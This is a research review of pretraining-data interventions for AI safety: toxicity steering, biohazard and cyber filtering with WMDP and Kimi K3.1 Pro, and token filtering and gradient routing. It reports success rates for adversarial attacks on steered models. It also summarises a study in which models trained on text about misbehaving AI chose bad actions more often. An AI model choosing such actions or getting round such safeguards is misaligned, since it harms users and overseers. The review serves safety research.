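This supports the first half of the explanation, but the rare features only caught up with the common ones. The toy experiment doesn't predict that too much of a feature would make it harder to control, as it did in the real models. The toy sources were also unrelated to each other, whereas toxic language tends to occur alongside particular topics. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between features that occur together can reinforce the signal instead of adding noise, so some entanglement may be useful.

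### What the probes found

The researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model. In the Olmo models they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. They ran 8,960 texts from Toxigen through each model and trained a separate probe on each of its 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. On texts not used to train the probes, average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The model with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which matters because the steering method described below uses only the heads whose probes are most accurate.

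An accurate probe shows that toxicity is easy to read from the activations, but it doesn't show that toxicity's direction is separate from those of other concepts. The comparison also includes the 25% dose but not the 10% dose, where steering worked best. The link between probes and steering has better support. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked better the more directly a model's output layer could read a concept from its activations.

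A second test used the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. About six were toxic for the model trained on C4 alone, and 11 for the model trained with 25% 4chan text. But the first list also included "Gay" and the second included "Jews". These words illustrate a problem raised in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), that a direction learned from limited examples can pick up other things that tend to occur with the target concept. Steering away from "toxicity" may partly mean steering away from any mention of minorities, and the Perspective API, also used here, would probably score the resulting text as less toxic.

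### What steering did

Inference-time intervention, often called steering, changes a model's activations while it writes but leaves its weights alone. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the original purpose was to make models more truthful. To reduce toxicity, Li and colleagues chose the 30 heads that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. As the model wrote, they shifted each of these heads' activations away from the toxic side. In simplified form,

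$$a' = a - \alpha v,$$

where $a$ is the head's activation, $v$ its toxicity direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. They tried strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for toxicity. Without steering, toxicity on Toxigen rose with the share of 4chan text up to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached about 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the level of the steered clean model. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a rise in it is a sign of collateral damage.

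| Treatment | Clean: Toxigen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
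| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

On Toxigen, the 10% model is clearly better than the clean model. Weak steering lowers its toxicity to 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while strong steering lowers the clean model's toxicity only to 19.82, at a loss of 2.88. At a loss of 2.88, a model assigns the correct next token about a fifth less probability, on a geometric average, than at 2.65. Adding toxicity labels to the training text, a rival method, came closer to the 10% model's result, with a toxicity of 18.99 at a loss of 2.73.

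The advantage is much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. Medium steering of the 10% model gives a toxicity score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, nearly the same trade-off as strong steering of the clean model, which gives 13.33 at 2.88. At a loss of 2.65, the 10% model scores 20, while interpolating between the clean model's results gives about 24. The advantage may be smaller on this test because the probes were trained on Toxigen text. If the steering used the same probes, it would work best on prompts similar to that text.

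The losses don't fit the entanglement explanation neatly. If toxicity overlaps less with other concepts in the 10% model, steering at the same strength should raise its loss less than the clean model's. Instead, medium and strong steering raised its loss by 0.23 and 0.61, about twice the clean model's increases of 0.12 and 0.28. The explanation could still be right, because the same nominal strength may produce a larger shift in one model than in the other. But the results would also make sense if the 4chan text only made the toxicity direction more accurate, without changing how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts.

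A plain instruction to be respectful, which needs no access to activations, also worked better on the 10% model. It cut toxicity by about 20 points on both tests with no measurable increase in loss. On the clean model, it cut Toxigen scores by nine points and barely changed RealToxicityPrompts scores.

Anyone who downloads the weights can skip these treatments, as they can skip output screening, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on clean data.

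### Fine-tuning gives a mixed answer

Developers more often change a model's behaviour by training it further. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on examples of good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Li and colleagues tried both methods with general-purpose datasets.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: Toxigen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
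|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan text made little difference. The best Toxigen score with it was 37.45, compared with 39.27 without it, which is a small difference to rely on with two pretraining runs per dose. But before fine-tuning, the 10% model scored eight points above the clean one, so fine-tuning at least removed its extra toxicity.

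The effect was much larger under DPO. Toxigen scores fell from 38.86 to 26.88, and RealToxicityPrompts scores more than halved. Loss rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 between the clean model and the best doses. This may be the study's most useful result for developers, because DPO is an ordinary post-training method and both toxicity scores clearly improved. DPO may benefit more than supervised fine-tuning because its training data includes answers to avoid, but the experiment did not test this.

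The researchers also attacked the steered models with adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, 46% of attacks on the clean model succeeded, compared with 38.5% on the 10% model. That is a difference of 15 out of 200 prompts, which could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model more, so some attacks may have failed only because its writing was less coherent.

### Adding toxic text is not the reverse of filtering it

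Li and colleagues added text from one extreme source, 4chan, to an already filtered corpus, C4, rather than removing scattered pages from a corpus. Besides being more toxic, 4chan differs from C4 because it consists largely of informal posts and replies. The study did not include a control model trained with the same amount of text from a well-moderated forum, so some of the benefit might come from conversational text, or simply from more text.

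The best doses were also higher than the share of toxic text a developer would get by switching off the filter. Mendu and colleagues counted about 4.1% of pages in raw web data as toxic. The nearest dose in the experiment, 5%, gave about two-fifths of the largest improvement on Toxigen under DPO. The researchers who ran the experiment advise developers to find the right amount by testing, and describe their 25% dose as deliberately exaggerated.

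In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested removal more directly. They scored web text for safety and compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on all of the text and the other only on text in the safest category. Both models then had safety training, followed by training on maths problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Afterwards, the model pretrained on all of the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. This is consistent with the 4chan experiment, but complying with a harmful request is different from writing toxic text, and the comparison provides little evidence about a milder filter.

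Several of the same researchers found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that training on safe text alone produced the least safe models before post-training. But the other models had trained on rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, so they got good examples as well as exposure to harm.

### How often does a concept have to appear?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how often facts must appear in training before a model represents them linearly, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They took 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they tried to approximate the model's mapping from subject to answer with a single linear formula, $o \approx Ws + b$, where $s$ is the model's internal representation of the subject and $o$ that of the answer.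 They then used the formula to edit the subject's representation and checked whether the answer changed as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis.

More than 90% of these edits worked once the subject and answer had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training. A model can also give correct answers about facts that it does not represent linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although only 44% of the edits worked. Each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average.

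If toxicity behaves like these facts, the number of toxic examples matters, not their share of the corpus, and a large corpus would contain plenty even after strict filtering. The 10% dose was roughly two billion tokens of 4chan text. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain as much toxic text if only 0.02% of it were toxic. The superposition argument suggests that share matters instead, because it depends on how common toxicity is relative to other concepts, which enlarging the whole corpus would not change. The 4chan experiment can't show which matters, since the number of toxic tokens and their share rose together. Merullo and colleagues studied only facts, and toxicity is much harder to count than pairs of names.

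Longer training might also make up for a lack of toxic text. She, Li and colleagues (*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, 2025) tried to steer one model at successive points in its training. Steering it towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through, when the effect rose sharply. Well before that point, the model could already express anger when prompted. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later than anger and fear, and less reliably. The Olmo models with 4chan text trained on roughly a hundredth of OLMo-7B's two trillion tokens, so the toxic text may have brought forward a change that longer training would have produced anyway.

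### Larger models and newer methods

In the closest larger test, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of bad behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and asked them to choose between good and bad actions as an AI assistant. Adding about 1% synthetic text about misbehaving AI systems raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but made no difference on a second set of questions whose scenarios the added text did not cover.

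After the same post-training, the model with this extra text made fewer bad choices than the model without it. The researchers suggest this may be the effect Li and colleagues described. But some other ways of adding such text caused harm that lasted through post-training, and adding text about AI systems that behave well helped far more. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of good behavior chose badly 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model with no added text.

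Better steering may also reduce the need for toxic text in training. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports cutting toxic output in two off-the-shelf models, from 8.42% to 0.06% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 5.92% to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-3B. Based on the reported perplexities, loss rose by about 0.16 and 0.12, respectively. Weak results from one steering method therefore don't rule out better results from another. But the paper doesn't show that a model can do without toxic training text, because these models may well have been trained on some. In *GAPS* (2026), steering a four-billion-parameter model only when the text so far was toxic preserved more general knowledge than steering all the time, for the same reduction in toxicity. This selective steering made little difference in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

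O'Brien and colleagues suspect that any benefit from keeping harmful text in the training data applies to propensities such as toxicity but not to precise scientific knowledge.

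## How much hazardous knowledge does a stricter filter remove, and what else goes with it?

Filtering out documents about dangerous biology can remove around half or more of what a model would otherwise know about the subject, with little measurable loss elsewhere. This is a better trade-off than heavy toxicity filtering offers. But researchers have published results for only a few levels of filtering, and the usual tests are barely precise enough to distinguish a strict filter from a slightly looser one. Hacking ability may be harder to filter out than biology knowledge. A large commercial model lost only about a tenth of its score on a hacking test when its developer removed cyberattack material from its training data.

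### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues designed the *Deep Ignorance* filter for open-weight models. They started from 24,453 biology papers collected for WMDP as examples of what a model should not know. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, then discarded those unrelated to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in hazardous and ordinary biology papers were in the hazardous ones, which left 6,178 terms.

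Fewer than a tenth of documents contain enough of these terms to go on to the classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold. Even the version that used the classifier throughout added only 0.83% to the compute used to train the model.

The keyword list alone catches nearly all hazardous documents, but also many harmless ones. On a set of test documents, it had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its precision on web text is probably lower, because about 36% of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, while the list alone removed 8.42%. If the classifier is right at that threshold, only about one in nine of the documents the list removed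 was hazardous, a precision of about 11%. The researchers did not measure precision or recall on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they think the false-positive rate is probably high.

Most of the two-stage filtering used a classifier threshold of 0.0105, which was low enough to reject many harmless documents too. Random samples of the removed text include a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmers' discussion about protecting software from reverse engineering. The samples also include a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B. Losing the basketball article matters little, but a hospital might want a model trained on the medical papers.

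### Why multiple-choice tests blur the response

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, has 1,273 questions written by specialists. It tests a model's recall, not laboratory skill or what the model could do with a document someone gives it.

A model can often guess the correct answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also found that three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options.

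Always choosing the longest answer would score about 46% on the full test, which makes it hard to tell how much knowledge a filter has removed. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%. If a filter removed every relevant fact and the model fell back on choosing the longest answer, its score would drop by only seven points. After the usual correction for chance, it would appear to have lost about a quarter of its knowledge instead of all of it. The filtered models scored 40% and 41%, so they were not consistently choosing the longest answer.

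The researchers corrected for shortcuts in two ways. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly without seeing the question. This helps, but the remaining 868 questions still contain some clues. Based on the published totals, the three models would score 27%, 29% and 34% on them without reading the questions. Some of their correct answers may reflect real knowledge, since a model that knows biology can rule out absurd options. Even on this corrected test, a model that knows nothing would probably score somewhat above 25%.

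The second correction hides the options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most likely answer as the model's choice. They exclude 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076. This completion test is much harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an off-the-shelf model of similar size, scores 72% on the full multiple-choice test and 46% on completion. A model can evidently contain the relevant knowledge and still not assign the highest probability to the correct answer's wording, so a completion score near chance (25%) does not prove that the knowledge is absent.

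Neither correction addresses the overlap between the filter and the test. The papers that supplied the keywords and trained the classifier include some that WMDP's makers used to write the questions. The filter is therefore well matched to the test, much as in the toxicity experiments, which used Perspective both to filter and to evaluate. It may remove less of the hazardous knowledge that those papers don't cover.

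### What the strong and weak filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, contained a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions.

The "strong" filter used the keyword list alone in both stages, removing 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The "weak" filter was identical in pretraining but added the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents and replaced them with others that the classifier had cleared. Two other models used the classifier during pretraining. In the table, "list" means the keyword list alone and "both" means the list followed by the classifier. The first two score columns show hazardous knowledge, so lower is better. MMLU is an exam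 covering 57 subjects.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Corrected multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 47.08% | 56.05% |
| List | List (strong) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 47.29% | 55.53% |
| List | Both (weak) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 54.05% | 57.88% |
| Both | Both | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 51.81% | 57.37% |
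| Both | List | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 48.86% | 56.22% |

Every filter clearly reduced hazardous knowledge, but the size of the reduction depends on the test. On multiple choice, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score and the weak filter removed 50%. On completion, the strong filter removed all of the above-chance score and the weak filter removed 84%. If a model with no hazardous knowledge would score 30% on the multiple-choice test instead of 25%, the multiple-choice reductions rise to 59% for the strong filter and 69% for the weak one. These results suggest that filtering removed somewhere between about half and nearly all of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio can detect.

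Which filter worked better also depended on the test. The weak filter was ahead by 1.4 points on multiple choice, and the strong one by 2.3 points on completion. With 868 and 1,076 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce either difference.

The weakly filtered model's low score on hazardous knowledge probably reflects missing knowledge rather than a lack of practice with multiple-choice biology questions. To check this, the researchers trained it and the unfiltered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after running the keyword filter over the questions. Both models gained about two points on hazardous knowledge, so the gap between them barely changed.

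### What went with it

General ability barely changed. The weakly filtered model beat the unfiltered one by 1.8 points on average, but nearly all of this came from LAMBADA, the word-prediction test on which heavy toxicity filtering lowered scores so much. The unfiltered model scored 47.08% on LAMBADA in this comparison and 51.87% in another that O'Brien and colleagues report, while the weakly filtered model scored about 54% in both. Its lead was therefore about seven points in one comparison and two in the other, so these results don't show that removing virology text improves reading.

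MMLU scores fell slightly with stricter filtering. The two models whose annealing data was filtered with only the keyword list lost about 1.7 points each, or 9% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. The weak filter lowered the score by 0.1 points. The unfiltered model's score differs by 0.8 points between the two comparisons, so the 1.7-point loss is not much larger than the noise, but it is similar in both models. It could come from the scientific papers that the list removed, from the replacement documents that the other two models received, or from both.

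The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately, and the filtered models did not do notably worse on it. This is probably their most encouraging result on side effects, since a crude filter would likely damage ordinary biology first. But they left virology and medical genetics out of this test because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio, and also left them out of the test of unrelated subjects. They therefore did not separately measure the harmless knowledge closest to the target, such as how common viruses reproduce, and a model could lose much of what a medical student needs while still doing well on the biology test.

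### What two doses can show about a curve

The strong filter removed about 8.6% of documents across both stages, and the weak filter removed about 7.8%. Both treat the first 500 billion tokens identically. Comparing either filtered model with the unfiltered one shows that removing around 8% of documents has a large effect. The difference between the two filtered models shows little about how the effect depends on the amount removed, because the amounts are so close and the weak filter also added documents.

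The evidence has a large gap between removing no documents and removing 7.8% of them, a range over which the completion score fell by about 10 points. If the drop is proportional to the share of documents removed, removing the most suspicious 1% would lower the score by little more than one point. If the effect levels off, reaching half its maximum when 0.5% of documents are removed, removing the same 1% would lower the score by nearly seven points. Both curves fit the published scores, so light filtering could be almost useless, or it could provide most of the benefit while sparing most of the medical papers.

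One result hints that the second possibility is closer to the truth. The model filtered with the classifier in both stages lost fewer pretraining documents than the strong filter removed, yet it scored about the same on hazardous knowledge. However, its completion score was already near 25%, the lowest level the test can meaningfully measure, so a stricter filter may remove more knowledge without lowering the score.

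Testing a model that has already been released may give a better answer. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, also lists models with an "extra weak" filter. This filter used a classifier threshold of 0.5 and removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. O'Brien and colleagues released the finished model but give no scores for it in their paper. Anyone with the hardware to run a model of this size could test it on WMDP-Bio and fill in the most useful missing point on the curve. Testing it would take far less computation than training a new model at another filter strength, since training each model took about five days on 128 high-end processors.

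### Anthropic's threshold experiment

Chen and colleagues, at the AI developer Anthropic, came closer to measuring how this trade-off changes as the filter gets stricter. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at several thresholds, pretrained a new model at each, and plotted the drop in each model's WMDP score against the performance it kept on harmless tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology.

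They give exact hazardous-knowledge scores for one threshold, 0.939. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which looks trivial until the 25% that guessing would earn comes off both scores:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67.$$

The filtered model lost one-third of the above-chance score. Each accuracy is uncertain by ±0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the loss is 33%, plus or minus about six percentage points. The researchers also chose this threshold from several they had tried, and results chosen partly because they look good tend to be slightly weaker when repeated.

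Shortcuts could make the true loss larger. Suppose that three of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance came from clues in the options, and that filtering left those clues as useful as before. Real knowledge would then have fallen from 5.7 points to 2.8, or by about half. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, a one-point change in the filtered model's score would also change the estimated loss by more than ten percentage points.

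At this threshold, none of the harmless scores dropped significantly. Across all thresholds, filtering did not seem to hurt prose, code, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology, while mathematics rose at some thresholds and fell at others, probably through noise. When the researchers compared different filters, though, they found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. Stricter filtering can therefore reduce hazardous knowledge with almost no other loss up to a point, beyond which knowledge of neighbouring sciences begins to suffer. That point matters most to anyone choosing how much to filter, and it will depend on the classifier. Chen and colleagues report the threshold, not the share of documents removed, so the 8% removed in *Deep Ignorance* cannot be placed on their curve.

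Their work on classifiers shows that a filter's test score can be a poor guide to its effect on the trained model. They tested several methods on artificial documents, made by having a model answer WMDP questions and harmless science questions. A large model given written instructions on what to flag did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running the large model over all the pretraining data would have been too expensive, so they used it only to check what the small one flagged. This combination didn't reduce hazardous knowledge, and scores on the dangerous questions rose slightly. Using the small model alone worked best. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. The result suggests that developers should judge a filter by pretraining a model on the filtered data and testing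 that model.

### A commercial model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed hacking ability rising steadily during training. The company traced this to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

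Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on exploiting real, recently disclosed software flaws, with three attempts at each. The version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released version on 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%.

These scores need no correction for chance because the test requires the model to exploit software flaws, not choose from four options. The cuts removed about a tenth of the model's successes and reversed a sixth of the new training's improvement over K3. Allowing three attempts hides some of the effect. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, a drop of around a fifth. Even so, the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor.

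Part of the explanation may be the stage at which Moonshot filtered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so anything K3 had already learned about security in pretraining was probably still there. It may matter more that a model can find a flaw in a program by reading the code carefully, and Moonshot kept the data that teaches it to do that. A model can't work out the properties of a particular virus from general biology in the same way. If this is right, removing more security text would bring little benefit, and a developer who wanted a large reduction in the ability to find flaws would have to give up programming ability as well. Moonshot's result is also consistent with a filter that missed a lot.

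Moonshot's stated aim, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model bad at hacking. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 points to 81%, which moved it from above a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%, to below it. The reduction was useful for that aim, but 81% is still high if the concern is whether the model could help an attacker. In a discussion on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page kept by one of the lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, one participant wrote that someone could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing", given how weak the effect looks.

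The loss of other abilities is harder to judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The released model is a strong programmer, but determining whether removing the security data weakened its programming would require running the same test on the version without the cuts.

### What other developers disclose

In a 2025 review, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked that it had worked. Since then, Chen and colleagues have reported a filtering threshold and its effect for Anthropic's experimental models, and Moonshot has reported the effect of filtering for a released model, but neither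 has published the share of data removed.

Publishing the percentage of documents a filter removes gives an attacker very little help, though companies may worry that describing a filter would help people get around it or reveal too much about their training data. O'Brien and colleagues published this percentage, the benchmark scores and the models themselves. They withheld the removed documents and redacted the parts of their prompts that contained information about biological threats.

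## How much does the hazardous text that a filter misses matter, and does model size change the answer?

A small amount of missed text can undo much of a filter's effect. In the main experiment on this question, slightly raising a good filter's error rate made it much weaker, while a poor filter already had little effect. Filtering also set large models back more than small ones, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. But that result comes from models with a few billion parameters at most, and other experiments suggest that larger models can learn from text that is too rare for smaller ones to learn from.

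Most filtering studies report how much text they removed. For this question, the amount of hazardous text the filter missed is a better measure, because a model can learn only from the text that remains.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring knowledge the models should keep. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, giving larger models proportionally more text.

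The experiments compared three kinds of filter. Document filtering drops any page that a classifier marks as medical. Loss masking keeps the page but doesn't train the model to predict the medical tokens on it. Token removal does the same and also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Loss masking leaves the surrounding sentences readable, but a model may still learn something about a medical word from seeing it in context.

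The researchers filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each level. When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical capability by the same amount, token filtering consistently reduced biology capability less.

Document filtering misses some medical text because that text is scattered through pages about other subjects. One page about water-saving greenhouses, for example, mentioned E. coli and salmonella in passing. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18%. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so removing those documents discards about as much harmless text as medical text. A model can learn from the scattered fragments that remain. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

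### Effective compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because each further reduction takes more training than the last. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into computing power. The effective compute slowdown is

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}},$$

where $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute that went into the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well.

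Suppose unfiltered models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 4.0, 3.4 and 2.9 on medical text. A filtered model trained with 100 units reaches only 3.4. An unfiltered model needs only 10 units to reach that loss, so the slowdown is 10-fold. If the filtered model had reached only 4.0, the slowdown would be 100-fold.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The increases in loss are much smaller. On the invented curve above, a 30-fold slowdown means a loss about 27% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means one about 86% higher.

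Model size is another way to express the result. When training text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model did about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 presumably relies on extending the unfiltered models' curve below that size, and "more than several hundred" is a safer estimate.

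Filtering also had a large effect in other tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model's answer still included contaminated food, while the answer from the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

### Why the gap grows with model size

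The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filter. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They filtered out Lisp code and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and kept general text and virology. The gap widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on the subjects they kept. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

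One suggestion is that a small model improves at any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn just as well from filtered text. A larger model trained on unfiltered text goes on to learn the subject itself, but one trained on filtered text can't.

If so, the gap widens partly because the unfiltered model improves. The filtered models in Rathi and Radford's experiment also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly. If the slowdown stayed at 30-fold, a document-filtered model with a trillion parameters would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 180 billion. The slowdown would have to rise as fast as the compute for filtered models to stop improving at all. A growing slowdown therefore shows that filtering is worth doing in large models, but not that large filtered models are safe.

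### What a few more mistakes do

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To test the effect of a less accurate classifier, they flipped some of its labels at random, which left some medical tokens in the training data and removed some harmless ones. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each error rate.

The slowdown fell as the error rate rose, following a power law. Suppose, for illustration, that the slowdown is inversely proportional to the square of the error rate. Raising the error rate from 11% to 15% then cuts the slowdown by 46%, while raising it from 41% to 45% cuts it by only 17%. Improving a filter's accuracy by a few points therefore increases the slowdown most when the filter is already accurate, which is usually when further improvement is hardest.

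This experiment changes two things at once, because each flip either adds to the residual or removes harmless text. Roland and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 800-million-parameter models. They hid the labels on half of the training data and treated that half as harmless, so the filter missed about half of the target text. These models were as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. That is a slowdown of about 1.2 times, so removing half of the target text had very little effect.

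Hazardous text that a model sees before filtering starts also counts as text the filter missed. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became roughly ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the last stage of pretraining should therefore expect much less benefit than one who filters from the start.

The mistakes in both labelling experiments were random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as one laboratory's jargon or documents in a language it handles badly. It could have a low overall error rate and still leave almost all the text on one dangerous topic in the training data.

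### Using a lower threshold to make up for a poor classifier

A developer with a poor classifier can still remove most of the target text by lowering its threshold for removal. Suppose this removes 99% of medical tokens and half of everything else. If the corpus is large, a lot of ordinary text still remains. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn most of what it needs from that text, because large models learn more from each example.

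Their results, for models of up to 521 million parameters, fit this argument. With more aggressive filtering, models moved closer to the ideal of predicting medical text badly and other text well as they grew. But at any given size, they predicted both kinds of text worse than less filtered models. A developer would need more compute and more text to recover the lost ability, and might not have the extra text.

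However, the researchers lowered the threshold of their best classifier, not a poor one. A poor classifier also tends to make mistakes on text similar to its target, so a filter that removes half of all harmless text might remove nearly all biology text. Lowering the threshold doesn't make up for poor accuracy either. When the researchers set several classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens each, the more accurate ones made better filters.

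### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed another approach, which lets the model learn from hazardous text but stores what it learns in a small group of weights that the developer deletes after training. For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to improve the model's predictions. When a batch contains text labelled hazardous, gradient routing blocks or weakens the updates to weights outside that group in the chosen layers.

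This can work even for unlabelled hazardous text. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, they also help predict unlabelled text about it, which leaves the other weights less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

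The researchers compared gradient routing with filtering in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove stories that mentioned trees or forests. Gradient routing removed more than filtering whenever some of those stories lacked labels. When all of them were labeled, retraining undid less of the removal with filtering than with gradient routing. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

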